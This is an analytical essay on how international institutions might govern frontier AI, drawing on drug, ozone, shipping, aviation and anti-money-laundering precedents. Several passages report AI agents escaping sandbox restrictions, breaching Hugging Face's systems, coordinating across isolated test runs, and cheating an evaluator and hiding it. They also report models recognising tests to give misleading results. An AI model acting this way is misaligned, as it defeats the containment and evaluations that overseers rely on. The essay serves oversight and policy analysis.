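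The standard shelf-life test reflects the climates of the Council's founding members. It stores a medicine at 25°C and 60% humidity, which suits Europe, Japan and most of the United States but is cooler and drier than conditions in Jakarta or Manaus. The Council issued guidance for hot climates in 2003 and withdrew it three years later, after countries in those regions had chosen different conditions. Regulators from Brazil, China and other countries have since joined the Council, which now has more than twenty members.

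Critics have also argued that the companies gained too much. Abraham and Reed, two British sociologists, wrote in 2002 that harmonisation had weakened safety testing. They cited long-term toxicity tests on rodents, for which the common requirement became six months, although American regulators had previously asked for twelve. Supporters replied that the later months rarely revealed anything new. Both may be right, but industry had a financial interest in shorter tests and was represented in the expert group that chose them.

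The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is the best evidence that continuous technical work can bring national requirements together. It is a limited model for AI because drug regulators could already refuse a medicine when they began working together, so they only had to agree on what evidence to require. Few countries have a regulator that can keep a frontier model off the market for lack of evidence, so an AI equivalent could produce excellent guidelines that companies are free to ignore.

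### How two AI assessments come together

Frontier AI has two international bodies of experts that might start such a chain. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists contributors from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Concordia AI, a Chinese group. UK AISI provides the secretariat. Government-nominated advisers comment on drafts but do not control the text.

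The UN panel has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Russia, Iran and Israel have one each. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and they serve until February 2029. Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair the panel.

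In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described writing its preliminary report in about three months, with a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other help. The panel included only findings with broad support, as Ressa explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), but no member had to endorse every sentence.

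| Assessment | Who picks the experts | Governments' power over the text | Time per assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, on climate | Elected leaders, from governments' nominees | They review drafts and approve the summary | Six to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and the writing team | Their nominees comment | About a year |
| UN panel | The UN Secretary-General, with a General Assembly vote | None | A year; the preliminary report took three months |

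The two AI assessments overlap. Bengio leads both, and the panel cites the safety report for some of its main conclusions, including the "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until acting may be too late. Their agreement therefore counts for less than agreement between separate groups would.

### What the UN panel found in 2026

In its July report, the panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, codes and technical standards. It found that they were fragmented and concentrated at the company level, and that their effectiveness was rarely measured. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This is a problem for the chain's second link, in which an expert network gives governments similar advice, because a government can hardly act on advice that nobody in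 it understands.

The panel also judged existing discussions between developers, states and scientists to be thematic, partial and ad hoc, and called for more sustained ones. It described a UN platform as a promising option. This comes close to arguing for a permanent forum, but the UN created the panel, whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which describes how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, the agents got round network restrictions between May and July 2026, communicated across test runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

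The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for loss of control that had come together in an incident outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel gave no probability of severe loss of control. It concluded that stopping this incident does not prove that people will keep control of more capable agents, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

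That last point supports a common incident record more directly than it supports common laws. The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle accidents, and made no recommendations. It relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and it could not have opened the case by itself.

Governments have so far used the two assessments mainly as material for discussion, and it is hard to name a national rule that either has changed. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of UK AISI, Adam Beaumont, discussed the safety report in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). All 193 UN members received the panel's July report just before the UN Global Dialogue. When the September brief appeared, the UN Secretary-General,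 António Guterres, welcomed it together with the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, and urged states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to WAM (2026). The call came out on the same day as the brief, so the brief can't have inspired it.

### Independence and political backing

The UN panel's design came out of a disagreement about how close scientists should be to governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more influence on nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution that created the panel left its working rules vague because states could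 not agree on them.

Oweke argues that scientists lose credibility if governments interfere too much, but lose their audience if governments have no part in the work. The IPCC's reports are slow and the negotiations over its summaries are increasingly difficult, but governments find it awkward to dismiss a summary they have approved. The UN panel can respond to an incident within weeks, but no government has endorsed the result.

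The United States opposed the panel from the start. In February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on the members, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. Washington called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. The United States, where companies build many of the leading models, is therefore one of the countries least likely to take the panel's advice, even though two Americans helped to write it.

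Independence from companies was less controversial in principle, but Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, also alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. This does not prove that anyone altered a finding, and the September brief was unflattering to OpenAI. But a government can use the allegation as a reason to ignore a conclusion it dislikes, so the panel would benefit from published rules on conflicts of interest.

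### What shared knowledge cannot settle

Haas's theory works best when governments do not know their own interests. Stephen Krasner, another American political scientist, argued in a 1991 article on global communications that governments often know their interests well. As in Fearon's bargaining model, they disagree over which of several good agreements to choose, and more research does not help them.

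For example, the United States and the EU might both prefer a common test for frontier models to two separate ones. The American version could rely on the interface customers use, while the European version could require deeper access to the model. The numbers here are invented, and each pair lists the American gain first.

| | EU adopts the American test | EU adopts the European test |
|---|---|---|
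| **US adopts the American test** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **US adopts the European test** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both sides do better under either agreement than with separate tests, but they can know every number in the table and still disagree about which agreement to choose. Krasner found that power usually decided such cases. Where states disagreed on principles and power was very unequal, as over broadcasting across borders and observing other countries from satellites, no common rules formed and the stronger states did what they wanted. This description fits frontier AI better than it fits the Mediterranean.

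Experts can still change how much each option is worth to each side. If joint work showed that testing through the interface missed most dangerous abilities, the American version might be worth less to both sides. The sulphur negotiators abandoned their uniform plan for a similar reason. Krasner's objection is therefore strongest where the technical question is settled and the sides disagree only about how to divide the gains, but most questions about testing AI are far from settled.

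Experts who work closely together can also make the same mistakes. Under the Basel Committee's 2004 revision of its capital rules, banks could hold as little as a fifth as much capital against a top-rated security as against an ordinary company loan. Supervisors in many countries trusted the credit ratings, and in 2007–08 banks on both sides of the Atlantic lost heavily on top-rated American mortgage securities. If each country had written its own rules, those rules might have been wrong too, but probably not all in the same way.

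AI evaluators face a similar danger. The panel noted that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. If every institute used the same test design, a model that recognised it could produce misleading results at all of them. A forum could reduce this risk by requiring common methods for comparison while letting each institute also run some different tests of its own. The results would be less uniform, but it would be easier to find mistakes.

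Company influence is harder to remove because companies supply the facts. In drug regulation, large firms pay for most trials, but the law requires them to hand over the results. AI institutes and the UN panel often depend on what developers choose to disclose. The July report found that safety tools rely on limited test data from companies, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. A company can therefore influence the agenda by releasing data on some risks and not others.

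### How far the chain reaches in frontier AI

The evidence is strongest for the first link, from regular joint work to common methods. Laboratories around the Mediterranean, drug regulators and bank supervisors all adopted common methods after years of working together, and the AI institutes have begun to do the same through their joint exercises and voluntary guidance. The drug regulators' work in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is also good evidence that common methods can enter national rules when regulators already have the power to demand results.

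It is less certain that experts change what their governments want. Haas's case supports this claim, Kapstein's account of Basel does not, and the studies of UN votes find a link whose size and cause are unclear. On frontier AI, the experts do not yet agree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not join their October call for an international body and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The UN panel also thought that developers had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. Under either diagnosis, test environments need to be better sealed, but under the panel's, companies would also have to change how they train models.

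Staff of the AI safety institutes are better placed than members of the UN panel to bring advice back to their governments, because they already work for them, while panel members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But governments can also stop the institutes' work. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving UK AISI early access to models for safety testing until 11 October 2026.

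It is still unproven that continuous work would bring American and Chinese rules on frontier AI closer together. China has a seat on the UN panel but no institute in the testing network, while the United States has an institute in the network but voted against the panel. A more realistic early test is whether two friendly regulators, such as Japan's and the EU's, accept each other's evaluations in place of their own. If they don't after several years of joint exercises, it would be unreasonable to expect rivals to do so.

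## How scientific findings become rules that can be revised

After experts agree on how to test a model, governments still have to make the test mandatory and revise the requirement as the science changes. A treaty that names a particular test may keep it in force for years after models have learned to recognise it. Governments faced similar problems in regulating chemicals, ships, aircraft and money laundering, and in each field they found a way to revise rules without negotiating a new treaty.

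### Why ordinary amendments take years

A government normally has to agree to a treaty amendment twice, first when its delegates vote for the text at a meeting and again when its parliament or cabinet accepts it at home. The amendment takes effect once enough governments have done both. A government can hold up an amendment it doesn't object to because its parliament is busy and no minister is pressing for a vote.

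The first conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, were hard to amend. An amendment usually needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which, as the IMO explains, normally meant more acceptances than had brought the convention into force. For example, the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) took effect after 25 states with half the world's merchant tonnage had joined. It now has more than 160 parties, so an amendment under the two-thirds rule would need well over 100 acceptances.

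Members voted in November 1993 to amend the organisation's founding treaty, and the change took effect nine years later, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a legal reference work. In December 2021 they voted for further changes, which i-law lists as not yet in force. i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* shows that a 1971 amendment to an oil pollution convention, concerning the tanks of oil tankers, never took effect.

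### Binding adjustments for the ozone layer

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and use of chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. It allows the parties to tighten the limits by "adjustment", a procedure that skips acceptance at home:

1. Expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics review the evidence at least every four years.
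2. A party proposes an adjustment, and the secretariat sends it to all the others at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest.
4. The secretariat of the UN, as depositary, notifies every party. Six months later the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

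A party can escape an adjustment only by leaving the protocol. It can leave with a year's notice once it has been bound by its obligations for four years, but the remaining parties must then stop trading the controlled chemicals with it.

The procedure worked quickly for CFCs. The original text required industrial countries to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. In 1988 a large scientific review found that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. In June 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000, and this adjustment took effect about eight months later. In November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The parties have never needed to use the vote, although the possibility of one probably discourages countries from holding out.

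At first, the two-thirds majority needed to win a vote had to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured industrial countries. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this condition with a requirement for two separate majorities.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the protocol's lists. To add another, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 they adopted an amendment adding HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications but did not take effect until January 2019.

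A treaty on frontier AI could treat a computing threshold as an adjustable number, but covering a new kind of dangerous ability would be like adding a new chemical to the ozone treaty, which requires an amendment. The ozone negotiators were also helped by the fact that companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a company that holds back its best model usually has nothing equivalent to sell.

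### Consent by silence at sea

The maritime organisation changed its procedure after governments adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS but none entered into force. The 1974 convention incorporated those amendments and introduced tacit acceptance, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*.

A government sends in a proposal at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee meets. All parties to the convention may take part, and two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the amendment if at least a third of all parties are present. The committee then sets a period for objections, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the period ends, so an amendment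 takes at least 18 months from adoption to take effect.

The procedure does not cover changes to the convention's articles or first chapter, which two-thirds of the parties must still accept. A state that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, and one that stayed silent can still exempt itself for a year. But a ship from such a state may have trouble in other countries' ports, where inspectors can detain vessels that lack proper certificates.

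The delay varies. According to i-law, amendments of May 2018 took effect on 1 January 2020, less than 20 months later, while those of May 2016 took effect on the same date, after more than three and a half years. Some of the delay is deliberate, because the organisation had begun to bring most changes into force together every four years so that shipowners would not have to refit their vessels constantly. AI companies can change software faster than shipowners can refit vessels, but they would still need time to rebuild an insecure test environment.

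The tonnage condition would cause difficulty if an AI body applied it to computing power instead of ships. In October 2025, the United States had about 78% of the combined computing power of the G7 countries and China, according to figures used by Abecassis and colleagues, so it could block any amendment alone. Raising the blocking share to 80% would mean it needed one partner, but the United States could then be outvoted and might leave.

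### Aviation standards that states may decline

A 1944 convention established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose technical rules are in annexes that its Council can change. The full membership elects the states that sit on the Council. A commission of aviation specialists drafts a standard with the help of expert panels and asks all member states for comments. The Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote and sends it to the members. It becomes effective after three months, or later if the Council says so, unless a majority of all members register disapproval.

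A state that cannot or will not comply with a new standard must tell the organisation how its practice differs. For a change to an existing standard, it has 60 days from adoption to do so. This allows the Council to set demanding standards without first persuading every government, and it lets pilots and airlines know where the rules differ. However, a state can claim to comply when it does not, or forget to report a difference.

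A country that refuses to meet ICAO's minimum standards may face restrictions from other countries, which must recognise its certificates for aircraft and crew only if it meets those standards. The United States also checks whether foreign regulators follow ICAO rules. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's regulator, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. This gave the airlines a strong interest in better regulation at home.

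An aircraft has to land, which gives the receiving state a point of control. A foreign customer can reach an AI model through the internet, and someone who downloads open weights can run them without further contact with the developer. A country could bar a company from government contracts and app stores, but would find it harder to keep the company out altogether.

### Reviews and lists in finance

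The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. Its 40 recommendations on money laundering and the financing of terrorism are not legally binding. Members decide by consensus, put the recommendations into their own laws, and then examine one another's compliance.

A review team consists mainly of officials from other countries. It checks whether a country's laws match each recommendation and, separately, whether they work, for instance whether prosecutors win laundering cases and courts confiscate the money. The team visits the country, usually for two or three weeks, and speaks to banks but does not inspect them. The members discuss the draft report before publishing it.

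Countries with serious failings get about a year to improve. If they don't, the Task Force may put them on its public "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Countries with the worst failings go on the blacklist, which in recent years has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Banks do most of the enforcement. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined billions and lose access to dollar payments, so many banks stop dealing with blacklisted countries. Grey-listed countries pay more for finance. An IMF paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. That is a large effect, but grey-listed countries usually already have problems that would worry investors, and the estimate depends on how well the statistical method separates the effect of those problems from the effect of the listing.

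The Task Force has changed laws more than results. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively. Powerful members can also tolerate poor ratings. Since 2003 the Task Force has asked governments to make sure that officials can find out who really owns a company. Reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating on this in 2016, but the Task Force has never put it on a list. Congress passed a law on this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

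Consensus also protects members. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not list it, despite Ukraine's requests. The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal describes a partial remedy in the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where members approve a country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it alone. The reviewers also accept laws that differ in form if they produce comparable results. That would matter for AI, because the United States, the EU and China are unlikely to write similar statutes.

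| | Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Shipping, SOLAS | Aviation, ICAO | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | A party, drawing on the expert panels | A government or the maritime organisation's committees | Member states, expert panels and the commission | Members and the secretariat |
| Who decides | All parties, by consensus or a double-majority vote | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting in the committee | Two-thirds of the elected Council | Members, by consensus |
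| Time from decision to effect | Six months after notification | At least 18 months | Three months or more, usually longer in practice | Immediate as a standard, but national laws take months or years |
| How a state can refuse | Leave the protocol | Object in time, or take a one-year exemption | Report a difference | Fail to legislate |
| What refusal costs | Loss of trade in the chemicals | Trouble for its ships in foreign ports | Other states may not recognise its certificates | Public listing, and banks that withdraw |

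### One finding, four timetables

Suppose a national institute finds that a new frontier model can attack the control systems of a power grid without human help. Suppose also that governments agree companies should keep such models off the internet until the models pass a containment test. The time it takes to adopt this rule would depend on the procedure the governments use.

If an AI treaty copied the Montreal Protocol, the time it took to turn a finding into a rule would depend on whether the treaty already listed the ability to attack infrastructure. If it did, the parties would only have to tighten a limit. They would meet once a year and need six months' notice, so they would decide between six and 18 months after the finding. The decision would then need eight months to come into force, as in 1990, for a total of 14 to 26 months. If the treaty didn't list this ability, the parties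 would need an amendment, which would take about 26 months to come into force instead of eight, based on the precedent of HFCs.

The maritime committee meets roughly every eight months and needs six months' notice, so a proposal would wait six to 14 months for a decision. The amendments of May 2018 then took about 19 more months to take effect. The aviation body usually needs about two years from the commission's first review to the day a standard applies. The Task Force has been much faster. It adopted new recommendations on terrorist financing on 30 October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and asked countries to comply by June 2002.

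AI developers release models quickly by comparison. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about one every three months. The last column below shows the delay divided by that interval.

| Procedure | Months until decision | Months until the rule applies | New models from one company in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, ability already listed | 6–18 | 14–26 | 5–9 |
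| Montreal Protocol, new ability | 6–18 | 32–44, and only for states that ratify | 11–15 |
| Maritime tacit acceptance | 6–14 | 25–33 | 8–11 |
| Aviation standard | About 16 | About 24 | 8 |
| Task Force recommendation | About 2 | About 9, if countries meet the deadline | 3 |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time governments would spend arguing about the content, and because the Task Force's nine months were only a deadline. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, the aviation body took 20 months to adopt a standard on tracking aircraft, which did not apply until November 2018.

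The number of new models matters less for a rule that describes an ability in general terms than for one that names a specific test. For example, a ban on connecting any model that can attack a power grid would cover each new version automatically. A sensible treaty would therefore describe the dangers broadly in its main text and leave the choice of tests to a technical annex that experts can change in weeks.

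Another way to save time is an interim ban. After tests showed that fires in lithium-ion batteries could overwhelm an aircraft's fire protection, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization decided on 22 February 2016 to ban them as cargo on passenger aircraft until a safer packaging standard was ready. The ban took effect on 1 April, less than six weeks later. But airlines could still send the batteries on cargo planes, so an interim ban on a company's best AI model would meet far more resistance.

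Governments could also agree in advance how to respond to a finding. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), by the chair of the Task Force's risk group, proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or stop. Because the two governments will not trust each other, Wagman thinks they need only make cheating detectable enough and harmful enough to the cheater.

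A trigger has the advantage of needing no new vote. But governments would have to define the warning signs precisely enough to avoid disputes when one appeared, and they would rely on companies to report most of them. A trigger also would not protect against a danger that nobody had listed.

### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wants an AI body modeled mainly on the Task Force. Writing in Foreign Affairs on 3 December, Trager (2026) sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. He thinks governments could found a standards body within months, through a summit or ministerial declaration.

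Members would adopt common safety standards and write them into national law. The standards might ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept third-party monitoring and evaluation. AI systems that develop their successors with little human involvement would have to operate under strict oversight, with people able to stop them. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not.

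Its reviewers would examine laws and decrees, which are public, rather than inspect companies. They could check this way whether the United States requires companies to report incidents, for instance. Trager adds two sources of information about practice: data from the firms that supply computing power, and agreements under which leading developers share information directly.

The penalty for failing would be a loss of trade. Members could refuse AI services from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and they could stop exporting advanced chips, cloud services and the most capable models to those countries. Trager notes that many countries control something the industry needs. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, Germany makes optical equipment, and South Korea makes memory.

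Wagman also prefers finance as a model. In a May 2026 essay in Fortune, she argued that nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. This is fair about companies but less true of the largest training runs, which need big data centres that are fairly easy to locate. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts about a similar idea, a technology stability board that would assess models, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026).

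The Task Force's history supports Trager on how quickly such a body can be founded, but less on how quickly it can enforce its rules. It published its recommendations within a year but did not list uncooperative countries until 2000, eleven years after it began. Its fourth round of reviews took about a decade, and South Africa joined the grey list more than three years after reviewers visited it. An AI body could shorten these delays by concentrating on the few countries that host frontier developers. Reviewing five countries every year would take the same yearly effort as reviewing 40 countries over eight years.

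Checking a country's laws is also easier than checking whether they work. The Task Force's own figures suggest that a country can have good laws and weak results. This gap would be harder to see in AI, where officials cannot count convictions or confiscated money. They would need to know whether a required evaluation was any good, which again raises the problem of access to the model. Computing providers are an imperfect source of this information, because some of the largest, such as Google, also build frontier models.

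The main doubt is who would enforce the rules against whom. Banks obey the lists largely because they fear American regulators. AI standards would affect American companies most, so allies of the United States would have to threaten their largest partner. The Netherlands has leverage because the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But ASML depends on American parts, including light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. Refusing to sell machines would also not affect the chips that American companies already have, so the pressure would build over years while the models changed every few months.

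Trager expects the United States and China to join, particularly if their trading partners do. He also proposes rewarding compliance, which may work better than exclusion. A company that could sell in 30 countries once its home regulator was certified would have a commercial reason to lobby for good regulation, much as the Mexican airlines did.

### Containment standards and an incident registry

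The proposal in October's open letter by about 400 scientists is narrower than Trager's plan and would be easier to start. Arab48 counted 406 signatures on the published list, while dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463. Besides the international body and its registry of incidents, the scientists want organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking abilities to contain them reliably, starting immediately, and at first to keep them physically or logically cut off from outside networks. The body would standardise safer ways to give the models internet access, and organisations would have to report containment failures to it.

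Isolating the models, like the battery ban, is a strict default that lasts until someone develops a better standard. It also gives companies a reason to help write that standard, because an isolated model cannot do many of the tasks customers would pay for. The signatories also want companies to work on making models behave as intended, but they do not want safety to depend on that work.

The letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun, who did not sign, sees the incidents in much the same way. Although he and the signatories disagree about how dangerous AI will become, they could support the same containment standard, as could a government that doubts the more alarming predictions.

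Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney who signed the letter, compared the registry to aviation accident investigation, from which the whole industry learns, according to Arab48. He added that countries could report to a common body without adopting the same regulations. That removes much of governments' worry about treaties. But airlines have learned from accident reports because investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders. The letter gives nobody a similar right to AI companies' logs, and an international body would have one only if national laws required companies to hand them over.

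The closest thing to a registry now is the OECD's AI incident monitor. Its entry on the escapes, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), groups incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. Because the monitor works from press articles, it can help spot patterns among public incidents but cannot find those that companies have kept quiet. Mandatory reporting would be meant to bring those to light.

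The letter calls for obligations, but a new international body could not impose them on companies by itself. States would have to impose them, through one of the four procedures or something similar. Six American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the month before, but the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, as Report noted.

### A network in place of an overseer

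*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Komaitis supports mandatory testing, common standards and incident reporting but doubts that a new central institution should run them. He fears that governments will come to depend on the companies they regulate for evidence, and thinks the remedy is more expertise in more countries.

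His model is the internet, where different organisations run different parts and none governs the whole network. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries allocate addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a coordination centre for security emergencies. Other countries, companies and universities created their own response teams, and in 1990 some of them founded a forum, FIRST, to exchange information.

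For AI, the national safety institutes would be equivalent to these teams. Common standards would let them compare an evaluation from London with one from Nairobi, or repeat a test designed in Singapore. An accreditation system would show which institutes were secure enough to handle frontier models. Komaitis expects local institutes to notice things that a central one would miss, such as failures in African languages or in a particular country's public services.

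This design could produce findings faster than any of the four procedures produces rules. The response teams are used to working in days. They usually warn the faulty software's maker privately, then publish after a set period, often 45 or 90 days. Even 90 days is about the time between two model releases. If an institute found that a model could attack power grids, the others could repeat the test and warn their own governments long before a treaty body next met.

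The internet is a weaker guide to how AI companies would come to adopt the standards. Network operators adopt the common protocols because their equipment cannot connect to anyone else's without them. An AI company gains no comparable benefit from a containment standard, which costs money and slows its work. Komaitis notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, and he leaves rules and accountability to governments. The network would supply evidence, but another procedure would still be needed to make the rules.

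The two designs fit together fairly well. Accredited institutes could test models and investigate incidents, and a small standards body could turn their findings into requirements and review whether governments enforced them. The Montreal Protocol divides the work similarly between panels that assess and a meeting of the parties that decides. But the ozone panels could rely largely on published science and on industry engineers who had substitutes to sell. An AI institute investigating a model's escape needs the model's logs, prompts and security settings. The model may not be on sale yet, and the competitors of the company that owns this information would also want to read the report.

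## How to share information that companies need to keep secret

A forum that investigates AI incidents or tests models before release would want four kinds of information from companies, and disclosing each kind could hurt a company in a different way.

| What the forum would want | Why | What disclosure could cost the company | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results, including those for unreleased models | To decide whether a model needs restrictions | Rivals learn what is coming; attackers learn what the model does well | Pass or fail against an agreed limit |
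| Incident reports | To find patterns across companies | Lawsuits, and a map of its security holes | A report without the company's name or the technical route |
| Safety methods | To spread good practice | Attackers learn how to get round a safeguard; rivals copy it for nothing | How well the safeguard held up under attack |
| Scale of training | To know which models to examine first | Rivals can estimate its budget and plans | A statement that a training run passed a threshold |

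A company that gives its incident log to an international body has to expect that plaintiffs will quote it in the next lawsuit. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Competition law is a less obvious risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in technical meetings, on the size of the tanks for a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. The agreement meant that none of their cars would clean exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would want a competition regulator's written assurance before agreeing in a forum to hold back some type of model.

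### Company secrets and state secrets

A company can disclose its own secrets if someone persuades, pays or compels it, but it is not free to disclose state secrets, and an employee who reveals one may go to prison. The same test result can be both a company secret and a state secret. A score on a hacking test starts as company data, but a government may classify it if it shows that the model can break into military networks.

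The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three contributors include a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the security risks of a proposed American body modelled on the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The body's tests of frontier models would soon produce national security assets, which examinations of stockbrokers have never done. Its early access to every company's models would also make it one of the most valuable targets in the world for spies.

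American practice has moved towards secrecy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that the White House had put the NSA in charge of evaluating risks from frontier models, although OpenAI wanted the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to do it. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting models, so only the companies that volunteer will know the details, according to Fortune (2026). Regulators in other countries therefore cannot tell what an American model had to pass.

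Managed access suits company secrets better than state secrets, because a state wants to hide its secrets from the forum's other members. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq lost much of their standing after American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection commission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The inspectors had left Iraq before air strikes in December 1998 and never went back, and the Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999. A forum that included both the United States and China would probably have to leave classified findings with national institutes and accept only their conclusions, which a rival government would have little reason to believe.

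### A model of the company's choice

Let *v* be what a company gains by sharing, such as advice on a flaw, and *k* what refusing would cost it in fines, lost sales or bad press. Let *p* be the chance that the information leaks and *L* the loss if it does. The company shares when

*v* + *k* > *pL*.

With *v* = 2, *k* = 1 and *L* = 100, it shares only if *p* is below 3%.

Each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak, which can change whether the company shares. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of three leaks is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, and the company shares. A fourth recipient raises the chance to 3.94%, and the company refuses. Sending the raw file to ten institutes would raise it to about 9.6%. Instead, one institute could read the file and pass its verdict to the rest.

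Outsiders find it hard to estimate even a careful evaluator's *p*. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). It warns staff against revealing event names on meeting-room displays, and even against confirming that they lack access to a model. Attackers still stole a key to public models in March and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. In May, others probed METR's systems while a faulty web service left some sensitive model data exposed. METR (2026) believes that nobody took any sensitive information.

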